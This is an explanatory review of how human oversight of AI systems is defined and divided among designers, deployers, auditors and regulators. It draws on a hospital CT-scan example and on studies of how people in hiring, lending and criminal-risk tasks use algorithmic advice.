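# How oversight of AI systems is distributed across designers, deployers, auditors and regulators

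## What does overseeing an AI system involve, and who could do it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system in use and intervening when something is going wrong. Legislators and companies now ask for it wherever a system could do serious harm. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee every system the Act classes as high-risk. Oversight is usually pictured as one person at a screen watching one machine do a task, and overruling it or pressing a stop button if it makes a mistake.

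That picture predates the systems people now apply it to. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, wrote about "supervisory control", in which a human operator directs a semi-autonomous machine from a distance. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that automation was creating, in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Researchers found the same situation in cockpits, nuclear plants and factories. Much of the vocabulary of the loop came from the debate over autonomous weapons. As Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, the lawfulness of using force can depend on whether a person is "in" the loop, where the process cannot proceed without them, or "on" it, where they can redirect the process. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in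 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find two older roles in today's AI products. The person who must prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, and the person who must authorise a consequential act comes from weapons policy. They add that developers, deployers and users should share the job, but that in practice it falls almost entirely on users.

Definitions of oversight still start from a single supervisor. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision by "at least one natural person", typically with authority to influence the system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the common understanding in much the same words. The phrase "at least one" allows for more supervisors but doesn't specify what the others would do.

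### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The framework grew out of a week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers in 2025. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Software may support them, and the work is often spread across several parts of an organisation or several organisations. In this framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

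Oversight has to be deliberate, so noticing a problem by chance does not count. A nurse who happens to spot an odd result has done something useful, but her hospital has no oversight until it gives somebody that job, trains them for it and gives them time to do it.

Monitoring means comparing what the system does, case by case or in aggregate, with a standard such as a performance threshold, a legal rule or a professional norm. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants action. Monitoring can fail because a cue never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it.

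An overseer can intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or passing it to someone senior. The definition also counts retraining or redesigning the system as intervention. Monitoring and intervening together form a control loop in which the overseer observes the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, if anything, acts on that decision, and then observes the result.

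Oversight is effective if it reduces harm, so neither the presence of an overseer nor a high number of overrides proves that it works. Suppose a diagnostic tool gets 20 scans in 1,000 wrong. An overseer corrects 12 of those errors but also overrules 15 results that were right. The hospital now has 23 wrong results instead of the 20 it would have had without the overseer, and whether patients are better or worse off depends on which kind of error does more damage. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for oversight. At the least demanding level, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, the human detects the system's errors and decides whether to override it. At the most demanding level, called synergy, the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, ideally so that human and system together do better than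 either would separately.

Researchers disagree about what counts as oversight. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the 2025 seminar, say that training, design and organisational conditions enable oversight but are not part of it. Sterz and colleagues also exclude monitoring system performance and making engineering decisions, though they include adjusting a system's parameters. They would not count an engineer who redesigns a faulty model as overseeing it, but Gaube and colleagues may well do so, provided that someone has assigned her to watch for the fault and act on it. Only this wider reading gives a role in oversight to people who work away from the system's day-to-day use.

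### Four kinds of actor and one hospital tool

Those people belong to four kinds of organisation. A designer, called a "provider" in EU law, develops an AI system or has it developed, and supplies it to others. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the system under its own authority. An auditor examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports the findings. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information, set conditions or impose penalties.

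The overseer is a person whom one of these bodies has assigned to monitor the system and intervene. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), anyone with the necessary skills could do this, including people trained to spot AI failures who could not perform the underlying task themselves. The paper also allows for a team of overseers and distinguishes the overseer from the user, who may simply be operating the system.

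Gaube and colleagues work through an example from radiology. A patient reaches the emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. Before any doctor looks at the images, an AI tool analyses them for signs of bleeding inside the skull. If it finds any, it marks the scan as suspicious, attaches a probability, highlights the region and moves the scan up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist reads the images, signs the report and alerts the neurosurgeons if necessary. The tool does worse when the patient has moved, when earlier surgery has changed the anatomy, when calcifications make the images harder to interpret, or when the scanner or the patients differ from those in its training data. A false alarm takes up the radiologist's attention, but a missed bleed can do more harm, because the lack of a warning may reassure a hurried radiologist and leave the patient waiting.

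Five parties have some control over this tool. Most of the detail below comes from Gaube and colleagues, who group accreditation bodies with regulators and describe no separate outside auditor. The auditor row is therefore based on the general meaning of an audit.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Maker (designer) | The model, its training data and tests; performance at hospitals that share their records | The model, the alerts and the interface |
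| Hospital (deployer) | Alert rates, overrides, incident reports and reporting times across its own patients | The patients for whom staff use the tool, local protocols and training; it can suspend the tool |
| Radiologist (works for the deployer) | The images, the patient's history and the tool's output in this case | The report, the order of reading, the call for urgent help |
| Outside auditor | The records that the hospital or maker opens to it, such as logs and replayed cases | Nothing directly; its findings can move the others to act |
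| Medical device regulator | Compliance reports, audit findings and notices of serious incidents | The tool's approval; it can order retraining, restrict use or impose sanctions |

Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner, and the tool begins to miss small bleeds on its images. A radiologist who catches a missed bleed sees only that case and corrects the report. The hospital's clinical safety officer, reviewing a month of records, may notice that the corrections cluster around the new scanner, and the clinical lead can then suspend the tool for those scans. The hospital depends on the maker to repair the model, and the maker may not learn of the fault until the hospital reports it. The regulator will probably hear even later, but only the regulator can compel a remedy at every hospital in its jurisdiction. Gaube and colleagues divide such work into three layers: real-time, where the overseer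 corrects one output; systemic, where the overseer changes the system or its use over many cases; and compliance, where the overseer enforces rules and contracts.

### What an overseer needs

The radiologist needs more than a place on the rota to be able to do what the hospital expects of her. Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions from what people need to reliably avert a risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met. The overseer must have an available action that would avert the risk (causal power), be able to carry it out (self-control), know about both the risk and the action (epistemic access), and want to avert the risk (fitting intentions).

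*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Merely observing does not count, and neither does what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a broken stop button or an objection that coworkers routinely ignore. How much power is needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. The radiologist has ample power over the case in front of her, because she can reject the tool's finding, rewrite the draft report and telephone a surgeon. She has less power over the cases she has not reached, because the tool has already reordered her worklist and an unflagged scan may sit behind a dozen flagged ones until it is too late for her correction to help. She has no power over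 the model itself.

*Epistemic access* is sufficient, though not necessarily complete, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. The radiologist knows anatomy and the patient's history, but she also needs to know the tool's particular weaknesses. A probability score that runs too high or too low reduces her epistemic access. Seeing the machine's answer first can also reduce it, since people who do so tend to pick out the evidence that agrees with that answer. One possible remedy that Sterz and colleagues mention is to withhold the output until the overseer has formed her own view.

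At four in the morning, an overseer is more likely to lack *self-control*, the capacity to decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A radiologist on a night shift tends to have the opposite problem, with too many scans, constant interruptions and too little sleep. Acting quickly doesn't in itself mean losing self-control, and someone who hits a stop button in a split second to save a worker from a robot still counts as being in control of what they do.

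An overseer has *fitting intentions* when they want to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests their due weight. A racist overseer of an admissions tool who overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour clearly lacks them. More often, two legitimate duties conflict. The radiologist both uses and oversees the tool, and she also has to meet the hospital's targets for how quickly she reports. Each second look at a doubtful result takes minutes. If she must also file an explanation whenever she overrules the tool, she may let the result stand. Sterz and colleagues warn that a rule meant to make overseers accountable can backfire in this way.

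Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who has fitting intentions. They don't list competence separately because it works through the other conditions, by making an overseer more likely to understand the situation and act well in it. Each condition comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. But since all four are necessary, more of one cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, better explanations of the tool's output would improve the radiologist's understanding but would not help a patient whose scan she opens too late.

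These conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that considerable empirical research is needed to establish how some practical factors affect them. Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by a result, reduced harm, whereas the four conditions describe the position a person is in beforehand. To count the harm it had prevented, the hospital would need a great many scans and a reliable record of the bleeds that everyone missed, but it can check before the first patient arrives whether the radiologist has the time, information and authority she needs. The conditions are therefore a practical way to compare arrangements, including those without outcome data, although an arrangement that meets them could still prevent little harm.

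The four conditions describe a single person, which matters when there is more than one overseer. In the case of the new scanner, the radiologist knows about a missed bleed and wants such misses to stop, but she cannot alter the model. An engineer at the maker could alter it but has not heard of the problem. The safety officer can see the pattern, but the most the hospital can do about it is stop using the tool. None of them individually meets all four conditions for the fault in the model. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for a risk, but only if each of them has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. They set aside responsibility that belongs to a group "for reasons of simplicity", adding that their definition could be adapted to include it. Langer and colleagues adopt the same four conditions and say that oversight may be spread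 over several people and roles, but they do not explain how the conditions would then combine, so it is unclear whether one person must meet all four or several people can meet them together.

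## What do people mean by human oversight?

Whether several people can meet those conditions together depends partly on which activities count as oversight, and researchers and regulators disagree about that. The phrase "human in the loop" is just as loose. Computer scientists apply it to an annotator who labels the training examples for which a learning system's predictions are least certain, and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux give both examples and propose sorting such cases by the part the person plays in causing the decision.

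### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux define a person as *in the loop* of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if and only if the process produces decisions by default without them, but they could intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change the process itself. The default is what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, which must open before anything gets through, and the person on the loop to a switch.

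Suppose a bank's software proposes to freeze a customer's account. The bank could require an employee to approve the freeze before it takes effect, or it could give her ten minutes to veto it. If she doesn't respond, the account stays open under the approval requirement but is frozen under the veto arrangement. Yet the influential scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 places the two arrangements at adjacent levels, five and six, as though the second merely gave the computer a little more authority.

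A good overseer will often have nothing to correct. If the employee's sign-off is compulsory, she is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. If it is optional, her decision to leave an output alone makes no causal difference to that output, which would have been the same in her absence. Baum and Laux still see her as contributing, because she has vouched for the output and would have stopped a faulty one. They think much of effective oversight consists of such watchful restraint. This is hard to verify, though, because a log without interventions looks the same whether or not she was watching closely.

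For Baum and Laux, an overseer is a person on the loop who has both the systematic preparation and the opportunity to watch the system consciously and step in when needed, with the aim of making the AI's risks substantially smaller. A person who acts as a gate is therefore not necessarily an overseer. For example, an employee who clicks "approve" on every freeze may not be overseeing anything, even though the process requires her approval.

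One person can be both in the loop and on the loop. The radiologist in the hospital example is in the loop for her report, which cannot exist without her, and on the loop for her worklist, which the tool reorders by itself but she can read in a different order. Baum and Laux worry about combining the roles because someone who has to keep a process moving has less critical distance from it. They suggest that an independent person should review patterns over many cases, or that the system should point out where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

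Someone who is able to intervene in a system may still lack an independent view of it. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. She can override its priorities and adjust its alarm thresholds, so she is on the loop. But after long use, her sense of which patients are in danger depends on the system's predictions, so she is checking the system partly against what she learned from it. Baum and Laux call this dependence *hybrid* intelligence, as opposed to *complementary* intelligence, where the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means.

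### Before, during and after the decision

Oversight by people on the loop can be *synchronous* or *asynchronous*. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene immediately. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews daily logs or weekly audits, and any correction, such as new settings or retraining, affects later decisions. The modes differ in whether the person can act before a given output takes effect, regardless of how much time passes. If a benefits office holds its decisions for a week and releases them only after someone has reviewed the batch, Baum and Laux count the reviewer as synchronous, with a delay.

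*Anticipatory* oversight means setting and revising the limits within which a system may act, before it acts. The overseer judges whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough, rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable. Design choices also limit what a system will do later, but Baum and Laux distinguish them from anticipatory oversight, which concerns a system already in service in a specific setting. Above all, anticipatory oversight requires that someone can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. If nobody can revisit a choice during the system's life, they class it as design. They leave open whether a person who sets limits is an overseer, since that depends on whether she meets their definition. Someone who set the limits and never looked at the results presumably would not.

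The timing of oversight also depends on whether one takes the designer's or the deployer's perspective. For the designer, a system's runtime lasts from its first deployment until it is retired. During that time, each deployer repeats a shorter cycle of configuring the system, using it, inspecting the results and configuring it again. A hospital that changes an alert threshold after a quarterly review is between two periods of use from its own perspective, but from the designer's it is adjusting a product in live use. Baum and Laux use this nesting to explain how people can be on the loop even though they are nowhere near the system when it makes a decision.

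The paper's main example is a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms the manoeuvre, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic, but the driver can overrule it, so he is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes by itself, too fast for him to correct it. But if he can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or the distance at which they trigger beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law, he has an anticipatory role. The same driver therefore has three different roles on one journey, and whether there is a human in the loop depends on which decision is being discussed.

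This scheme grew out of a simpler one in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023), an article on how to design oversight given that overseers are fallible. Laux divided overseers by whether their involvement could have changed the system's initial output ("counterfactual influence"). First-degree overseers have this influence and are typically people, such as judges or doctors, who make a decision with the help of an AI prediction. Second-degree overseers correct decisions afterwards, for example by checking system logs.

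Laux had already described these two kinds of influence as constitutive and corrective, but the later paper changes who counts as an overseer. Under the 2023 scheme, a judge who weighed a risk score was overseeing the tool because she was involved in the final decision. Under the 2026 scheme, she must also hold a corrective position for which someone has prepared her. The earlier scheme also did not easily fit a person who watches a live system with a veto, since she acts while the decision is being made but only to correct it. The later paper treats cause and timing as separate questions, so it can classify her as a synchronous overseer on the loop.

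### Oversight or control?

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight and uses "supervision" for the two together. The distinction comes from research on company boards, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means monitoring what others do without doing it oneself. Control is operational and takes place before or while a system runs, for example through programmed limits or a person with a shutdown procedure. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, as with incident reviews, appeals and liability for harm. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight aims to detect them, correct them or give people a reason to avoid future ones.

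Manheim and Homewood don't apply this distinction consistently. Later in the same paper, "active oversight" involves people monitoring a system in real time and intervening. They also classify red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults, as oversight, even when it happens before deployment. They explain the overlap by saying that oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to control.

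Manheim and Homewood also show that whether a person oversees a system from outside or forms part of it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In their example, a human inspector rejects faulty products from an automated production line. She oversees the system from outside if "the system" means only the machines, but she is a human in the loop, and part of how the system is controlled, if it includes her. Both descriptions fit the same production line. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice as a management decision with practical effects, because it influences how the company documents and runs the line. Baum and Laux face the same problem, since their classification of the driver depends on which decision they are looking at.

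The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes nearly the opposite view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the definition of oversight from Sterz and colleagues. It accepts that oversight can happen at different stages of a system's life, but it covers only real-time oversight. It considers this kind potentially the most consequential because a person can still review what the system is doing and step in before the output takes effect.

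Here is how the three accounts would classify four ordinary tasks, going by their definitions:

| Task | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision before it can take effect | In the loop; not oversight in itself | Control | Real-time oversight, if the review is more than a formality |
| Watching a live system with the power to stop it | Synchronous oversight, if the person is prepared for it | Control by definition, though they also call it active oversight | Real-time oversight |
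| Reviewing last month's decisions and changing the settings | Asynchronous oversight, on the same condition | Oversight, which leads to control when the settings change | A useful check, but outside the paper's focus |
| Setting limits in advance and revising them | Anticipatory; oversight only if the person meets their definition | Control | Oversight before the event, also outside its focus |

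Some of this disagreement is only about words. On all three accounts, averting a harm requires someone or something able to act in time. The accounts also cover different systems. The EDPS discusses automated decisions about people, such as those on benefits, credit and jobs, where a case can often wait for review. Manheim and Homewood also discuss fuel injection, which is too fast for anyone to supervise, and AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the developers may not understand.

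The choice of definition affects who counts as an overseer. If oversight means review and governance, the typical overseers are managers, auditors and regulators, and the radiologist is exercising control. If it means real-time supervision, the typical overseer is the radiologist, and the regulator has a secondary role. A company required to provide "oversight" could satisfy the first definition with a monthly committee while nobody was able to stop a harmful output that day, or the second by having someone monitor outputs while nobody noticed recurring errors. Gaube and colleagues' three layers of oversight include both review and real-time supervision. That seems the safer usage, provided that whoever claims to have oversight says which kind they mean.

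The EDPS's argument for real-time supervision also has a gap, which the EDPS points out in its own paper. Supervision "before the output takes effect" protects people only if it also happens before the harm. If a system picks out people for the police to arrest and search, an officer may review the case and release them, but by then they have already been arrested.

Baum and Laux's narrower point about approvals also matters for the law. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under that wording, a perfunctory human check might be enough to avoid the restriction, although official guidance calls for more than a token gesture. Baum and Laux read the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight as a demand for a working switch and a person prepared to use it, which would mean that a record of approvals, however long, is not evidence of oversight.

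Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure of oversight when nothing better exists. Suppose a reviewer sees 90 per cent of a system's decisions, spots half of the errors among them, and can correct 80 per cent of the errors she spots. If errors are equally common in the decisions she does not see, she corrects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36 per cent, of all errors. Because the rates are multiplied, a reviewer who spots every error but has no power to correct them scores zero. The measure does not account for correct decisions that she wrongly reverses, or for how serious the errors are.

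### What the person is there to do

These definitions assume that the person is there to reduce risk, but legislators may have other reasons for wanting a person involved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use the phrase for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They chose this definition because it reflects how most regulators think, but they criticise it for hiding the many other ways people affect a system. They identify nine roles that such a person might have, often several at once.

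In a *corrective* role, the person fixes mistakes, counters bias or adapts a general recommendation to an unusual case. A doctor does this when software assumes that a blood transfusion will be available but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. In a *resilience* role, the person takes over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when an autopilot fails. In a *justificatory* role, the person gives reasons to the people affected. *Dignitary* roles exist because some people believe it is degrading for a machine alone to decide something important about a person's life. In an *accountability* role, the person is there to be held responsible, whether or not she could have changed the outcome. *Friction* roles slow things down. For example, requiring a human to approve each trade would slow high-frequency trading. *Interface* roles help users deal with the system, and *warm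 body* roles preserve jobs. A person in a *stand-in* role merely demonstrates that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently have this role.

A person who is well placed for one role may be useless for another. Corrective and resilience roles come closest to what Baum and Laux mean by oversight, and a person with a veto can perform both. A friction role, which slows decisions down, requires someone who must approve each one, because a veto causes no delay when it isn't used. A prisoner who wants to know why a board refused him parole will probably not be satisfied with a monitor who could have intervened but saw no need to. A person might also fulfil a dignitary role while making the decisions less accurate. Crootof and colleagues accept that a regulator may reasonably want this, but they argue that unless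 the regulator says what the person is for, nobody can tell whether adding her has worked.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows both the appeal and the limits of the corrective role. Its MIDAS system accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found errors in 93 per cent of these fully automated cases, compared with 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the accusation. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure the reviewers' effect. Still, an error rate of 44 per cent means that human review did not make the process safe.

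Pairing a person with an algorithm can combine their weaknesses as easily as their strengths. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for policymakers' usual mistake of expecting only the strengths, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Algorithms are fast and consistent but bad with unusual cases, while people are slow but good with context. The person can slow the algorithm down and make it less consistent, while the algorithm's speed leaves the person no time to consider the context. Automation also changes the human's job, often into one that people do badly, such as staying alert for hours when nothing happens.

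Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. Increasing human control was sensible considering only the machine's weaknesses. But the captain didn't know that manual mode removed several safeguards and allowed one helmsman to transfer the steering to another without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. They conclude that the law should regulate the whole system of human and machine, including its interface, training and working conditions, rather than treat the human as a component that makes up for the machine's defects.

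### The human as an oracle

"A human is involved" can also describe a system that consults a person once or a hundred times, and whose results depend entirely on her answers or not at all. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes these differences precise using the *oracle machine*, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a step-by-step program that can pause at certain points to put a question to an outside source, called the oracle. It receives an answer immediately and continues, without learning how the oracle reached that answer. In the paper's model the human is the oracle, and she need not be correct or even consistent.

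The program's possible courses form a tree that branches wherever the human's answer can change what the program does next. A question is *real* if at least two of the branches that follow it lead to different sets of possible results. If a program asks for someone's opinion and then does the same thing whatever the answer, the question is not real. The human can also stop the program at any question, but stopping produces no output, so the power to stop does not make a question real.

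Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three set-ups by the number of real questions the human answers. In *trivial monitoring*, there are none. The machine computes a fixed function of its input (a total function, in mathematical terms), and the human can only let the result through or block it. In *endpoint action*, the human answers exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction. In *involved interaction*, which corresponds to a Turing reduction, the human answers more than one real question, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the machine processes each answer before the next question.

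A route planner could work in any of these ways. It could present one route for the driver to accept or reject, or offer several and let him choose. It could also plan the journey with him, including where and when to travel and how many stops to make. Arrangements that are mathematically equivalent aren't always equally usable, however. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to a single choice from 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, but a driver who can answer twenty questions couldn't use a list that long. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people don't behave like abstract oracles.

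The categories in this classification do not match those of Baum and Laux. If the car cannot leave until the driver accepts the only route on offer, Baum and Laux would call him a gate, and so in the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues would call him a trivial monitor, because his answer cannot change the route. Like many people in approval jobs, he is necessary to the process and has almost no say in it. However, "trivial" refers only to his effect on the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues call the power to stop a crucial safety role. They still believe that involved interaction has the most potential for safety and that the law should encourage it. Their case for this is mainly theoretical. They also concede that long interactions bring fatigue, unclear roles and accumulated bias, so whether more questions lead to fewer harms still has to be tested.

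They also claim that explaining a system unavoidably trades off against assigning responsibility for what it does. In involved interaction, each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing, which breaks one large black box into a series of smaller ones. But every answer also affects the later steps, so it becomes difficult to tell which human or machine contribution led to a bad result. In endpoint action, the human's contribution is obvious, but everything before it may remain opaque.

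The argument for this trade-off is informal, because the mathematics defines the set-ups exactly but does not measure responsibility or explainability. Suppose a lending tool asks a loan officer thirty questions and then refuses the loan. An investigator with a full record could change the seventh answer, run the program again and see whether the refusal stands. But a different seventh answer might have led to different later questions, and nobody knows how the officer would have answered them, so attribution would take work and some guessing. Still, the record that makes the process easier to explain is also the investigator's best evidence about who contributed what, so the two goals partly support each other here.

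A simple set-up also doesn't guarantee that the right person is held responsible. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Chiodo and colleagues classify the set-up as trivial monitoring, since the driver could take over but could not otherwise influence the car's decisions. She was looking down, allegedly at her phone. But Uber had not programmed the software to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian, and the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. The criminal and civil liability fell on her. Her part in the crash was easy to identify, but how much blame she deserved was not. Sterz and colleagues hold that responsibility requires knowledge and the power to act, so a better explanation of a system can make its overseer more responsible for what happens, because it lets her know what she is approving. Chiodo and colleagues' more modest claim is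 better supported. They argue that as more people and more steps shape a result, it gets harder to say how much each contributed, even with a complete record.

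## How well does a single human supervisor perform?

To find out how many errors a human reviewer will catch, researchers usually compare people deciding alone, the machine deciding alone, and people deciding with the machine's advice. Even an exact description of the reviewer's place in the process does not predict how many she will catch.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores from criminal justice. American courts use these scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend before trial, but a judge makes the final decision. Green and Chen asked online participants to make such predictions and showed some of them the algorithm's score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been. The score also influenced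 them unevenly, raising their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. The participants weren't judges, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use scores than of what happens in court.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved choosing between options, while content creation tasks tended to show gains. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to automate the tasks that machines do well. An average can hide the value of a reviewer who makes several small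 mistakes but prevents one disaster. Even so, the study is strong evidence against assuming that a human check improves a decision by default.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a larger experiment with people who hire and lend for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages.

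In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". To simulate a job, each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. An investment turned this into 300 units, and the applicant then decided how much to send back to the lender. The researchers could therefore compare anyone's choices among the applicants with the applicants' real records of work and repayment.

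They then trained four models, two for hiring and two for lending, to predict which applicants would be in the top 30 per cent. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out those two characteristics reduced accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent in lending and from 91.3 to 84.5 per cent in hiring. Gaudeul and colleagues did not keep a separate test set, which they warn may make the models look more reliable than they are. "Fair" here means only that a model ignores gender and nationality, so it can still treat men and women differently if, say, their incomes differ.

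In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries chose among these applicants. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Each professional first stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. They then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Those with a model also saw its grade for each characteristic and its overall grade. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

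The researchers also told the professionals with the fair model that relying on it would keep them from discriminating. They warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and few overseers outside a laboratory get such a plain warning.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the model every time, but those with a model earned no more than those without.

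The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model. Choices made with the generic model also disadvantaged Italian applicants, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. The advice had only a slight influence, but 477 people made 12 choices each, and a slight influence in the same direction across all 5,724 choices changes the total.

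The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones, and people's stated preferences for a gender or nationality showed up in their decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that prejudiced people used a fair model's grades as a baseline to discriminate more precisely. Personal preferences had about the same influence in all three groups, which suggests that the model's bias and the person's bias add together. The person therefore appears to follow the model when the two biases point the same way and to overrule it when they point in opposite directions.

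Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The Commission's short summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that overseers were just as likely to follow either kind of AI but leaves out how seldom they followed it. Readers could conclude that the overseers were obedient, when most of them made their own decisions.

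Whether the experiment shows that oversight "does not prevent discrimination", in the paper's words, depends on what the professionals' choices are compared with. Because they disregarded so much of the advice, their choices were probably less skewed than the generic model's own ranking would have been. But they seem to have reduced the bias without targeting it, and they also lost the model's useful information. The screen showed the grade for gender on its own line, so a reviewer could have ignored that line and used the rest. That would have been close to what Gaube and colleagues mean by synergy, but the professionals as a group did not achieve it.

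Afterwards, 13 of the professionals took part in interviews and group sessions. They described themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide a decision, and least willing to trust it to judge "soft" qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They also complained that nobody had told them when to override the model, or whether their decisions had turned out well.

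Thirteen volunteers cannot represent 1,411 people, but their answers suggest why a warning was not enough. Someone who believes her job is to apply the firm's preferences may not regard a biased recommendation as an error. She would lack fitting intentions, one of the four conditions for effective oversight, and a better display would not supply them. The lack of feedback is a complaint about working life, but it also limits the experiment, since people who learned how their applicants had performed might have learned when to trust the model. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the project, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, but does not test whether this helps.

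### How attention fails

Some studies of reliance on AI find that people ignore good advice, while others find that they accept bad advice. People may follow advice selectively, which could partly explain this apparent contradiction. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies of this pattern, including one by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that front-line officials trusted an AI recommendation when it confirmed their professional judgement. Such officials would appear biased towards the AI when it agreed with them and averse to it when it did not.

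Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, often begins when a person sees the output before the evidence. Suppose a loan officer opens a file and sees the recommendation "refuse" before she reads anything else. That recommendation becomes her starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. She then reads the file looking for reasons to refuse, and most files contain a few. Once she finds them she stops, because looking further takes effort and other applicants are waiting. Since the tool is usually right, her short checks usually end well, and she learns to consider them sufficient. When the tool is wrong, she has no independent judgement to compare with its answer.

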